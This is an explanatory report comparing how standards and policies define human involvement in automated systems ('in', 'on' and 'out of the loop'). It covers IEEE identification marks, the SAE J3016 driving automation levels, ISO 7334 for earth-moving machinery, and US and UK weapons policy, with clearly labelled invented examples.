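For the general public, the first level in the draft of 7001 requires a system to identify itself as an autonomous system at the start of an interaction. IEEE 3152, the *Standard for Transparent Human and Machine Agency Identification*, is wholly about identification of this kind. Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, a personal account that doesn't represent IEEE's position, lists five things that people should be able to tell apart:

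- a real human being, unfiltered and unaltered
- an autonomous AI system
- a hybrid entity that operates under human oversight
- a human whose actions an AI steers
- media that AI has significantly altered

The standard provides marks for these. A chat window might show an icon when the conversation starts, a telephone line might play a spoken notice, and a file might carry metadata that other software can detect. According to Watson, the standard's categories depend on who or what controls the content or communication. The standard does not cover how the AI reaches its decisions.

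The third category, hybrid, is the closest IEEE's AI portfolio comes to the informal phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". For example, an AI might draft a payments office's replies to suppliers who ask where their money is. A clerk could be in the loop, approving each draft, or on the loop, watching the replies go out. Both arrangements seem to belong in the hybrid category, so a supplier who sees the mark would learn that a person oversees the replies, but not whether a person read the one they received.

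The fourth category has no counterpart among the loop phrases. Suppose the clerk telephones the supplier and reads out sentences that an AI puts on the screen. The clerk is in the loop by the informal definition, because no word reaches the supplier unless the clerk speaks it. But by Watson's list, the clerk may be a human whom an AI steers, which is almost the reverse of human oversight.

The boundary between the two categories is harder to draw. A clerk who approves every draft without reading it could be described as overseeing the AI or as carrying out its instructions. Asking who controls the content is a sensible test, but it requires knowing what the clerk does, and the people who attach the mark may know only what the software allows the clerk to do. Watson expects future versions to refine the definitions of hybrid systems. The fifth category can also overlap with the others, because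 it describes the media rather than whoever is behind it. A real clerk whose voice has passed through an AI filter would no longer be "unaltered", although the clerk still decides what to say.

A mark under IEEE 3152 is meant for the supplier at the other end of the conversation, whereas most definitions of human oversight concern what the operator can do to the system. A company that runs a fully autonomous chatbot can label it as such without assigning anyone to watch it.

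### Decisions across a life cycle

IEEE's white paper *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) covers the decisions people make over the whole life of a system, especially a military one, while phrases like "human in the loop" direct attention to the person present when the system runs. The paper's abstract describes a "granular means" of identifying the technical considerations that matter for meeting legal requirements and guiding ethical discussion. The framework is also meant to help determine which humans are responsible and accountable.

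There are therefore many decisions by different people rather than a single loop. The abstract doesn't name the life cycle stages, so the following example of a testing stage is invented.

An army is buying a system that detects drones approaching a base and recommends shooting them down. An operator must approve each shot. Before the army accepts the system, testers try it in clear weather and find that it rarely mistakes a civilian drone for a military one, but they run out of time to test it in fog. The technical consideration at this stage is the unknown error rate in fog. The legal consideration is whether soldiers relying on the system could still tell military targets from civilian objects. The ethical consideration is how many mistaken shots would be acceptable to protect the base. An official who knows about the missing test accepts the system for use in all weather.

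Months later, on a foggy night, the operator has five seconds to respond to a recommendation and no other information. The operator is in the loop, but the official's decision to accept the system without the test probably did more to determine whether a civilian drone would be shot down. To examine why the official made that decision, investigators would have to look at the system's whole life cycle, not only the approval button.

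Spreading responsibility over a life cycle can also dilute it. The operator could blame the official, the official could blame the testers for not pressing the point, and the testers could blame the schedule. A granular framework can help with this, but it would be of little use to an inquiry unless people had recorded who decided what and on which evidence. Attention to earlier decisions also doesn't settle whether a person must approve each shot, because an army could design and test a weapon with great care and then let it fire by itself.

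IEEE's standards site lists the document as a published white paper, and the group responsible for it has no approved standards and no active projects. The document is easy to mistake for a standard because IEEE's digital library labels its record "IEEE Standard" and marks it "active". The paper is meant to inform people who make decisions about these systems. Unlike US weapons policy, it binds no armed force, and manufacturers can't claim to conform to it as they could to a standard.

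### Definitions side by side

The white paper builds partly on Ethically Aligned Design, an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. That initiative had already faced the problem of inconsistent vocabulary. Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017) compiled *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* to make the language of IEEE's ethics committees and standards working groups more consistent. They asked the chairs which terms needed explaining, then searched journals in several disciplines from 1970 to 2017 for definitions, preferring those that were cited most often or were the most comprehensive.

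The result is a table with a row for each term and a column for each of five disciplines. Two of its rows bear directly on human involvement, and they look like this in paraphrase:

| Discipline | Autonomy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Governing oneself, including forming goals and carrying out plans | Holding something in check |
| Computing | Having control over one's own internal state and behaviour | A controller that adapts as conditions change |
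| Engineering | Acting from one's own ends, so that nobody else is responsible | No definition |
| Government, policy and social sciences | A local government's freedom from undue constraint by higher levels | Physical changes that make a workplace safer, such as fume hoods |
| Ethics and philosophy | Being one's own person, not simply directed from outside | A superior actor's restriction of what others can choose or do |

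None of the definitions of control specifically covers a person's ability to stop or correct a machine. The philosophical definition comes closest, because a clerk who can cancel a payment restricts what the software can do. The engineering column contains only an invitation to suggest a definition, even though the idea of the loop came from control engineering.

The entries for autonomy also have different consequences. If the payments software were autonomous in the engineering sense, nobody else could be held responsible when it paid a fraudster. A company would hardly want to concede that its software is autonomous in the computing sense if a court might then read the word in the engineering sense. The computing entry also includes a narrower idea, user-autonomy, which an agent has if it can choose an action without the user's intervention. This is close to the informal question of whether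 a system needs a person, but the entry lists four other kinds of autonomy, including the ability to violate a norm.

Jordan and colleagues describe the glossary's definitions as a repository of possibilities, none of them final or mandatory, and a disclaimer adds that the content doesn't represent IEEE's views. Even an entry for "human in the loop" would therefore be a candidate for discussion, not an IEEE definition. IEEE-USA (2024) describes a later edition with six categories instead of five, including one for international law and policy. It presents the glossary as a resource for teams whose members use the same word differently.

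Such a table is useful to a working group that has just discovered its members are using the same term in different senses. The group still has to pick a definition, though, and may prefer to write its own, as the drafters of 7001 did for transparency. Winfield and colleagues argue that a standard needs a definition that works for its own purposes, because arguably no definition of an ethical value can be universally accepted. That is a reasonable way to finish a standard, but it makes the next group likely to define the word differently.

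### The simulation sense

An older IEEE document, the *Standard Glossary of Modeling and Simulation Terminology* (1989), set out to establish standard definitions for terms in use in the computer field. Whether it defines "human in the loop" has not been confirmed. It may not, because the glossary excludes phrases whose meaning a reader could infer from the component words, as well as terms considered parochial to one group. The US Department of Defense (1998) lists the IEEE glossary among the references for its own simulation glossary, so the IEEE text had some influence on official vocabulary, but the listing doesn't show where any particular definition came from.

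In simulation engineering, the phrase does have a settled meaning, which is a live person at the controls. AcqNotes' *Human in the Loop*, a page on defence acquisition, describes it in much the same way. ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, from a computing society's simulation group, equates the term with simulation-based training, such as a pilot learning on a flight simulator. It adds that engineers can use the same method to see how people perform with a system that does not exist yet.

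In the payments office, this would be a new clerk practising on a simulated batch of invoices. The exercise needs the clerk, but no real payments are made. If the real software later pays every invoice without supervision, the company could still truthfully say it used human-in-the-loop simulation in development. An IEEE definition in this sense, if there was one, would therefore be a poor guide to whether anybody supervises an AI product. It would also have no current standing, since IEEE withdrew the glossary in March 2000.

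### Projects under way

Several unfinished IEEE projects could still produce something more relevant. The most likely candidate is P3123, on terminology for AI and machine learning (the "P" marks a project that has not yet become a standard). IEEE's one-sentence summary of the project doesn't mention human roles, but a terminology standard would be the natural place to define them.

P7009.1 covers interventions when an autonomous or semi-autonomous system behaves anomalously. It is probably the project closest in subject to ISO/IEC's work on controllability, though its summary doesn't specify whether a person or another machine intervenes. It accompanies IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on fail-safe design. When 7009 was still a draft, IEEE-USA said it included a way to certify a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong". This scale, like others from IEEE, doesn't measure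 how much a person takes part, so software that stops cleanly when the bank's connection drops could be at the strong end even if nobody is in the office.

P7999, a project IEEE approved in September 2024, uses "oversight" in a different sense, to mean ethics oversight in organisations that develop or use AI. One part would set criteria for qualifying the people who do this work, and another would cover certifying organisations. A qualified person might review the payments software before the company buys it and object that suppliers have no way to appeal. The clerk who watches the five o'clock queue does a different job and wouldn't need the qualification. IEEE also approved P3396, a project for a recommended practice on AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility, in September 2023. Its scope includes the role of AI in decision-making and human agency, so it might cover how far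 people should stay involved, but the scope doesn't mention a scale or definition of that involvement.

Two projects in the portfolio are about agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. P3394 would define natural-language interfaces through which agents, applications and human users communicate. These interfaces could carry approval requests, but the project's summary includes no rule about which actions need approval. P3428 is about agents for education and covers their components, life cycle and states. A state in which the agent waits for a teacher would be relevant here, but the summary doesn't mention one.

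IEEE may have begun other agent projects with a more relevant scope in 2025 or 2026. Its portfolio list is unreliable for recent work, because in January 2026 it still showed IEEE 3152 as a draft, months after Watson had told readers where to buy the published standard.

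## Driving automation levels and their counterparts in other industries

The best-known levels of automation are the ones for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, defines six, numbered 0 to 5. The general AI scale in ISO/IEC 22989 uses almost the same names, from assistance to full automation, but J3016 also defines the role of the person in the car at every level. SAE first issued the document in January 2014 and revised it jointly with ISO in April 2021. ISO's technically equivalent version is ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), or PAS 22736. SAE's version is free to download, while ISO's costs 181 Swiss francs.

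### The questions that separate the levels

J3016 bases the level of a driving automation feature on who does each part of the "dynamic driving task", who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only under certain conditions. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, such as steering, braking, signalling, and watching for hazards and reacting to them. It doesn't include deciding where to go or whether to make the trip.

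| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | Limited |
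| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The conditions in the last column are the feature's "operational design domain", for example motorways in fair weather. If the system fails or the car is about to leave that domain, a person or a system has to take over, which is called the "fallback". A person who performs the fallback can carry on driving, but a system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. Even a Level 5 car may need to do this in a snowstorm that no human could drive through.

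A level applies to a feature, and only while it is switched on. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, doesn't count either.

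The manufacturer assigns the driving automation level. SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively verify it, so the level reflects what the designers intended. Someone who ignores the road while using a Level 1 system is still the driver. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it all day and takes the wheel when necessary.

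Under a rule like this, the level of the payments software that could work alone but is set to wait for a clerk would depend on what its maker designed it to do. The disadvantage is that the level then gives little information about what people actually do. The supervisor of the Level 4 prototype may be more attentive than the driver of a Level 2 car, who may be watching a film.

### One motorway feature at Levels 2, 3 and 4

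Suppose a car has a feature that steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead on motorways. On one journey, a ladder falls off the lorry in front, then one of the car's radar sensors fails, and finally the motorway ends.

At Level 2, the driver must notice the ladder and react, because the feature detects only some hazards and may not warn of those it misses. If the radar fails, the feature may switch off, and the driver must immediately do all the driving. The driver also takes over at the end of the motorway. A feature can be Level 2 even if it lets the driver take their hands off the wheel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE magazine editors Brooke and Visnic that General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise was a Level 2 feature. Super Cruise didn't guarantee a warning when something went wrong, so it used a camera to check that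 the driver was paying attention.

At Level 3, the feature deals with the ladder. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to supervise and becomes a "fallback-ready user". When the radar fails, the system issues a "request to intervene" and slows down, but keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes the wheel. It also issues a request before the motorway ends. Wendling adds that a Level 3 car must handle every urgent, safety-critical situation itself before handing over control, and that German law already requires this.

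The Level 3 user must also respond to obvious faults that the system may not detect. SAE International gives the example of a burst tyre, which pulls the car noticeably to one side. The user isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. If the user is asleep and misses a request to intervene, the car might be able to stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights, but this last resort doesn't raise the feature to Level 4.

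At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. If the radar fails, the feature moves the car out of traffic and stops. Near the end of the motorway, it alerts the passenger that it is time to drive, and if the passenger sleeps through the alert, it brings the car to a safe stop. A passenger who wants to drive sooner may have to wait. In a tight curve, for instance, the feature can hand over control gradually, whereas a Level 2 or Level 3 feature releases control as soon as the user asks.

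The informal loop phrases fit these roles badly. None of the three versions waits for approval before it steers or brakes. The Level 2 driver is on the loop for steering, since the car steers by default and the driver can correct it. But the driver is also responsible for spotting the ladder, and so is more than a supervisor.

The Level 3 user is even harder to classify. SAE International distinguishes between monitoring something and being "receptive" to it. People who leave a building when they hear a fire alarm are receptive to the alarm, but they weren't necessarily monitoring it. The Level 3 user only has to be receptive, so "on call" would be a closer description than "on the loop", which suggests too much attention, or "out of the loop", which suggests too little responsibility.

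J3016 avoids the problem by not using the phrases. It uses the word "loop" only in the engineering sense, describing the driving task as nested loops, with steering and speed control in the innermost and manoeuvres in the next. A Level 4 feature automates both. The choice of destination lies outside them, so a passenger who tells a driverless taxi where to go directs the journey but takes no part in the driving.

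### Giving permission at Level 4

One of the J3016 examples of Level 4, the second-highest level of automation, includes an approval gate. A driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over, and stops. A "remote assistant" looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle doesn't move on until a person agrees, so there is a human in the loop in the informal sense.

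The vehicle is still at Level 4 because the assistant gives advice and doesn't drive. If nobody answered, the vehicle would hold up traffic, but it would already be stopped. The levels in J3016 depend on who drives and who handles failures, not on who gives permission.

Wendling gave Brooke and Visnic an example in which the distinction is narrower. A double-parked car blocks the lane, and a driverless vehicle can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The vehicle signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers it past the car with a joystick, this is remote driving, and the vehicle is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the vehicle is at Level 4. The two would probably look the same to an oncoming driver. In both cases, the vehicle would have stayed where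 it was if a person had not made a decision.

The interviewers suggested in 2021 that remote support was still some way off. AVSC (2026), a consortium that belongs to an SAE affiliate, has since published a best practice for training and assessing the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. It also covers the assistants' well-being and the design of their screens and controls. Although voluntary, the guidance is useful evidence that even the companies that build these vehicles distinguish "no driver" from "no human involvement".

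### Why the car industry could agree on a scale

Driving is a single task that nearly every car maker understands the same way, so the committee could list its parts and ask who does each. No such list exists for AI in general. Software that pays invoices and software that reads X-rays have few steps in common, so a general scale has to use broad terms such as "sub-function" and "mission".

A car usually has one driver's seat, and the person in it can be the driver, the fallback-ready user or a passenger. SAE International defines these roles so that they don't overlap, although a person can move from one to another during a trip. Driverless fleets complicate this because they also need dispatchers and remote assistants. A bank's payment system might involve several people from the start, including a clerk, a manager who sets limits and an auditor who checks a sample a month later.

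The definition of fallback perhaps did the most to make agreement possible. When a car can't continue, it usually makes sense to stop somewhere out of the way. The difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether the person or the system is responsible for getting it there. This responsibility would be much harder to assign for software that gives advice, because bad advice keeps having effects after the software stops.

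SAE International largely adopted a set of levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had already proposed, adding a sixth level for full automation as well as definitions and examples. The international association of car makers then aligned its own levels with SAE's. According to SAE International, the joint working group for the 2021 revision had members from nine countries.

J3016 also imposes no requirements. A manufacturer whose feature turns out to be Level 3 instead of Level 4 hasn't violated anything, and the document warns readers not to call such a feature unsafe or non-compliant. Committee members can presumably compromise more easily on a definition that doesn't force anyone to redesign a product. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that the scale is a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent.

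SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combined two separate matters into one set of levels: who does the driving and where the feature works. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles bad weather and mixed traffic on open roads is a much greater technical achievement. SAE's document therefore treats the levels as categories and not as a ranking, though numbering them from 0 to 5 makes it hard to prevent people from ranking them.

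Arguments about J3016 continued outside the committee after its members had agreed. Wendling conceded that the document had been "fairly controversial from the start", and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, covers its evolution and the criticisms of it. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, J3016 first gave engineers common terminology for technical matters and only later expanded to include human roles.

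Regulators also use the levels, so the boundaries matter more than they would if the document defining them were only used voluntarily. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes rules that will apply to Level 3 and Level 4 systems from 1 July 2027. These systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard doesn't cover Level 2 systems, which are in 70.5% of passenger vehicles according to Chinese government data. A manufacturer can therefore gain or lose from the level it assigns to a system, and a regulator can't safely take that level on trust. China's standard at least provides for safety reviews and confirmatory tests.

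### What the 2021 revision tried to clear up

Most of the confusion concerned the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. In the 2021 text, a feature reaches Level 4 only if it can always perform the fallback itself. Some features can pull over by themselves if a hard shoulder is free, but they are still Level 3 because they might have to rely on the user if they failed on a bridge with no shoulder.

Marketing departments had meanwhile invented "Level 2-Plus" for features that seemed too good for Level 2. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that there is no such level. A feature that does all the driving under normal conditions but sometimes makes a mistake the driver has to catch is still Level 2, because the driver must pay attention all the time. J3016 rules out fractions such as 2.5 for the same reason. This seems right, since a driver who watches the road only part of the time can't expect to catch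 every mistake.

The revision also added the terms for remote support, so a driverless vehicle can now be at Level 3, provided that a remote user is ready to take over. Earlier editions reserved such vehicles for Levels 4 and 5. SAE International avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. The committee also removed some American jargon to help non-native speakers of English.

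Several common words are on a list of terms to avoid:

- **Autonomous.** In robotics the word meant the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people now use it for almost any automated car. Some cars also depend on outside communication, and even the most advanced ones obey their users.
- **Self-driving.** It can mean that no driver is present, that nobody is performing the driving task, or that a system is doing any part of it.
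- **Unmanned.** A vehicle with nobody inside might be driving itself or might have a remote driver.
- **Control.** Engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it, and "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car.

The advice on "control" stands out because other standards and policies rely on the word. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is about controllability, and much of the debate over weapons is about human control. SAE International prefers to specify who performs the driving task, which works well for cars but depends on having a defined task.

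Another revision is on its way. DIN lists a joint project, with a start date of 8 August 2023, to turn the ISO version into a technical specification. ISO's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as the published one. SAE may be further ahead, because GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes an item called "SAE J3016-2026". Anyone who specifies a level in a contract would do well to include the date of the edition.

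### What the driver is paying attention to

J3016 describes the role that designers intend for a person. Researchers who study what drivers actually do often use the phrase "out of the loop". *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* finds no consensus on how to define the concept precisely or measure it. The paper reviews existing definitions and proposes concepts from research on driver behaviour as the basis for a shared one.

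ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/TR 21959-1, 2020) is an obvious place to look for a standard definition. This technical report covers the performance and state of drivers in automated driving. Its clause for terms and definitions is empty, but later clauses explain many concepts. If the report defines the loop phrases, it probably does so in clause 6, on human states. That clause isn't in the free preview, so whether the report defines them is unconfirmed.

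The part on handovers shows that the report is about both physical and mental involvement. When a driver hands over to the system, the physical change is complete once the driver's hands and feet no longer affect the car. The mental change includes making sure that the system has really taken over, and the driver's behaviour makes it less obvious when this is complete. A driver who let go of the wheel several seconds ago could still be checking whether the car stays in its lane.

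ISO describes three ways for the driver to resume driving:

1. The system asks. For example, it detects an internal error and issues a request to intervene.
2. The driver notices that the system has reached its limits. In a construction zone, a Level 2 feature might follow lane markings that no longer apply, without giving any warning.
3. The driver simply wants to drive, perhaps to leave a congested motorway and find a faster route.

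The second is the most demanding, because the driver must detect the problem before solving it. All three concern attention and physical control rather than approval, much as in the older research on pilots who lose track of what the autopilot is doing. A Level 2 driver who watches a film has full authority to correct the car and is still the driver in J3016 terms, but may well be out of the loop in the research sense.

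The automation level also affects which activities count as distractions. ISO calls reading or telephoning a secondary task when driving is the primary task. From Level 3 upwards, driving is no longer the person's primary task, so reading can take its place. But the report describes sleep as commonly unacceptable at Levels 2 and 3.

The ISO report takes its levels from SAE International's J3016 but defines "automated driving" differently. SAE reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the whole driving task. ISO uses it for any phase in which a system from Level 1 to Level 5 performs some part of the task. A motorist using adaptive cruise control is therefore engaged in automated driving according to the ISO report but not according to J3016.

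### Excavators and other machines

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), or ISO 7334, is a similar vocabulary for excavators, bulldozers and dump trucks. Much of it comes from the approach to cars, including the operational design domain, the fallback and levels defined by who does what. In one example, a level 4 feature is driving a machine along a haul road when a failure occurs, and it moves the machine off the road before stopping. J3016 has almost the same example for a car on a motorway. The two standards differ more in how they deal with people.

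| | Cars (J3016) | Earth-moving machines (ISO 7334) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered levels | Six, from 0 to 5 | At least levels 1 to 4; the full list isn't in the free preview |
| What the levels grade | Who performs the driving task and the fallback, and whether conditions are limited | The roles of the operator and the system in operating the machine and in the fallback |
| The person at level 3 | Need not supervise, but must take over when asked | Has ultimate responsibility for safe operation |
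| A person who can make the machine stop safely | Can still be a passenger | Is an operator |
| A person who helps or oversees without operating | Remote assistant | Supervisor of autonomous system |
| "Autonomous" | A word to avoid | Works without an operator but with limited interaction from a supervisor |

At level 3, both scales involve a person, but in different roles. The user of a Level 3 car can read until the car prompts them to take over. The operator of a level 3 excavator remains ultimately responsible for safe operation, even when a feature is there to reduce a hazard. That doesn't necessarily mean the operator must watch every movement of the bucket, but an operator who assumed the car definition applied, and read while the excavator worked, would be taking a serious risk.

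ISO 7334 also treats stopping differently. A driverless car may have an emergency lever that makes it find a safe place to stop, and a passenger who pulls it is still a passenger. Under ISO 7334, anyone who can cause the machine to reach its "minimum risk condition" counts as an operator, whereas a supervisor of an autonomous system controls the machine only indirectly and doesn't perform the fallback. Read literally, the definition makes a mine supervisor with a working emergency stop an operator too, and it becomes doubtful whether the machine is autonomous. The intended meaning may be narrower, but the question is likely to arise because a stop button is the most common form of human oversight.

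ISO 7334, which covers earth-moving machinery, defines automation as automatic operation with interaction from an operator, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 defines it by the absence of human intervention. Their definitions of autonomy also conflict. An unoccupied dump truck that follows a fixed route while a supervisor watches from an office can be autonomous under ISO 7334, but not under ISO/IEC 22989, because it can't change its own goal or domain. Different committees wrote the two standards with different machines in mind.

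The contrast is even clearer at level 5. On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, whereas a Level 5 car in J3016 can drive anywhere a human reasonably could without anyone's help. A supplier who promises "level 5 automation" without naming the scale could be offering a system that needs a person's approval to act or one that operates without human help.

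The table omits schemes from several other industries, including IEC 62290 for urban trains, the International Maritime Organization's work on autonomous ships, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's classification of AI in aviation, and IEC TR 60601-4-1 for medical electrical equipment. ISO 7334 has an annex that compares its levels with those for agricultural machinery, which suggests that the committee didn't expect readers to match the numbers unaided. A company that runs both tractors and excavators would need that annex to write one set of instructions for its drivers.

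## Weapons policy: human judgment and human control

In weapons policy the loop phrases have written definitions, but the best known come from a campaign group, Human Rights Watch, and bind no state. *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. Two days after the report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, which uses different terms. Diplomats and campaigners have since argued mostly about two other phrases, "human judgment" and "meaningful human control".

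### In, on and out of the loop in "Losing Humanity"

*Losing Humanity* has three categories, which it presents as a common way of dividing up robotic weapons:

- **Human in the loop.** The weapon can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command".
- **Human on the loop.** The weapon does both "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions".
- **Human out of the loop.** The weapon is "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction". This wording comes from a follow-up paper, Human Rights Watch (2013), which compares the categories with the American policy.

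These definitions are close to the informal meanings. In all three categories the weapon can select the target, so a person who only approves the weapon's choice still counts as in the loop.

The override could be almost useless if the operator has only a second to use it. The follow-up paper therefore uses "fully autonomous weapons" both for weapons with nobody in or on the loop and for those whose operator is technically on the loop but supervises too little to make a difference. That seems sensible, but it means that classifying a weapon requires knowing how fast it fires and how many other weapons the same operator is watching, as well as what controls it has.

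### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines three kinds of weapon system. The right-hand column isn't part of the directive.

| Term in the directive | Definition | Nearest loop phrase |
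|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous system that lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | On or out of the loop |

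Human Rights Watch made the last two matches in 2013, when the middle term was still "human-supervised". The first match is looser because a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its own way to the target after launch, counts as semi-autonomous as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only targets the operator chose. An operator can also select a group of targets at once, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group.

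The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new edition drops the word "human". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A second computer program therefore could not be the operator, although it could be the "external agent" in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive doesn't use the word "loop". A Human Rights Watch press release (2013) described the first edition, issued in 2012, as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. This overstated the requirement, because the 2012 edition allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending a base or a crewed vehicle, and it let senior officials approve autonomous weapons for other purposes.

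What the directive does require, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. Its glossary defines "failure" and "fielding" but neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The surrounding rules supply some of the content:

- The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
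- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.
- Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before the armed forces start using them. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too large to handle otherwise. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

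The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. A statutory provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, at least requires notice of the waivers.

### The order to rewrite it

President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, and required an annual review after that. Whether the department has issued the new version is unconfirmed.

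The memorandum requires AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Like ISO/IEC's specification, this definition doesn't require a person to do the monitoring. An update could therefore keep the 2023 test, reword it or rely more on the chain of command. The chain of command is a different safeguard because it establishes who is responsible for an attack without ensuring that this person considered it beforehand.

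A separate targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish, does use the loop terms. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight.

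"Initiates" is a stricter criterion than the one in *Losing Humanity*. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the officer has given the command, but the software arguably started the process. In response to the Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical, so it would be hard to prove false.

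### Which loop?

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* is a discussion card for British defence teams, made with Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. According to the card, people who use the phrase often don't specify which loop they mean. The loop might be a high-level strategic decision or a single operational task, and human involvement can change during an operation.

The card's example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of air, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but nobody is in it if it means the guidance that follows.

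Adding more labels doesn't solve this problem. The card lists six positions, the usual three plus "over", "beside" and "after the loop", and acknowledges that some may need to be combined to be useful. It also defines "in the loop" as human input at every stage, so an officer who only approves the final shot would be in the loop as *Losing Humanity* uses the term, but not as the card defines it.

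According to the policy quoted in the card, Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, isn't developing any, and will always keep its weapons under human control. The card concludes that knowing where that control starts and finishes is essential, and examines it throughout a weapon's life, much as the IEEE white paper on defence systems does.

### One air-defence engagement

In this invented case, an air-defence battery protects a base. In the evening, the base commander authorises automatic mode for the night. She limits automatic firing to a zone 15 kilometres across, to the hours between midnight and six, and to aircraft that approach the base without sending a friendly identification signal.

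A radar detects 24 objects. Within a second, the software marks 22 as hostile drones and two as birds, but one of the 22 is a medical helicopter whose transponder has failed. The first drone will arrive in 40 seconds, and a lieutenant has five seconds to cancel before the interceptors start to launch.

| What "the loop" means | What happens | The human's position |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The software picks out 22 of the 24 objects | Out of the loop |
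| Approving a strike | Interceptors launch unless the lieutenant cancels | On the loop |
| Planning the campaign | Nothing can fire automatically until the commander sets the limits and authorises the mode | In the loop |

All three answers are correct. An army could truthfully reassure the public that a human was in the loop, even though a critic could point out that no human chose to fire at the helicopter.

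Each loop also offers a different chance to save the crew. The lieutenant has five seconds in which he or she might notice that one "drone" is unusually large and slow. The commander had the whole evening, and could have asked the nearest hospital about night flights or kept the battery from firing automatically along the helicopter route. But she could not know that a transponder would fail at two in the morning.

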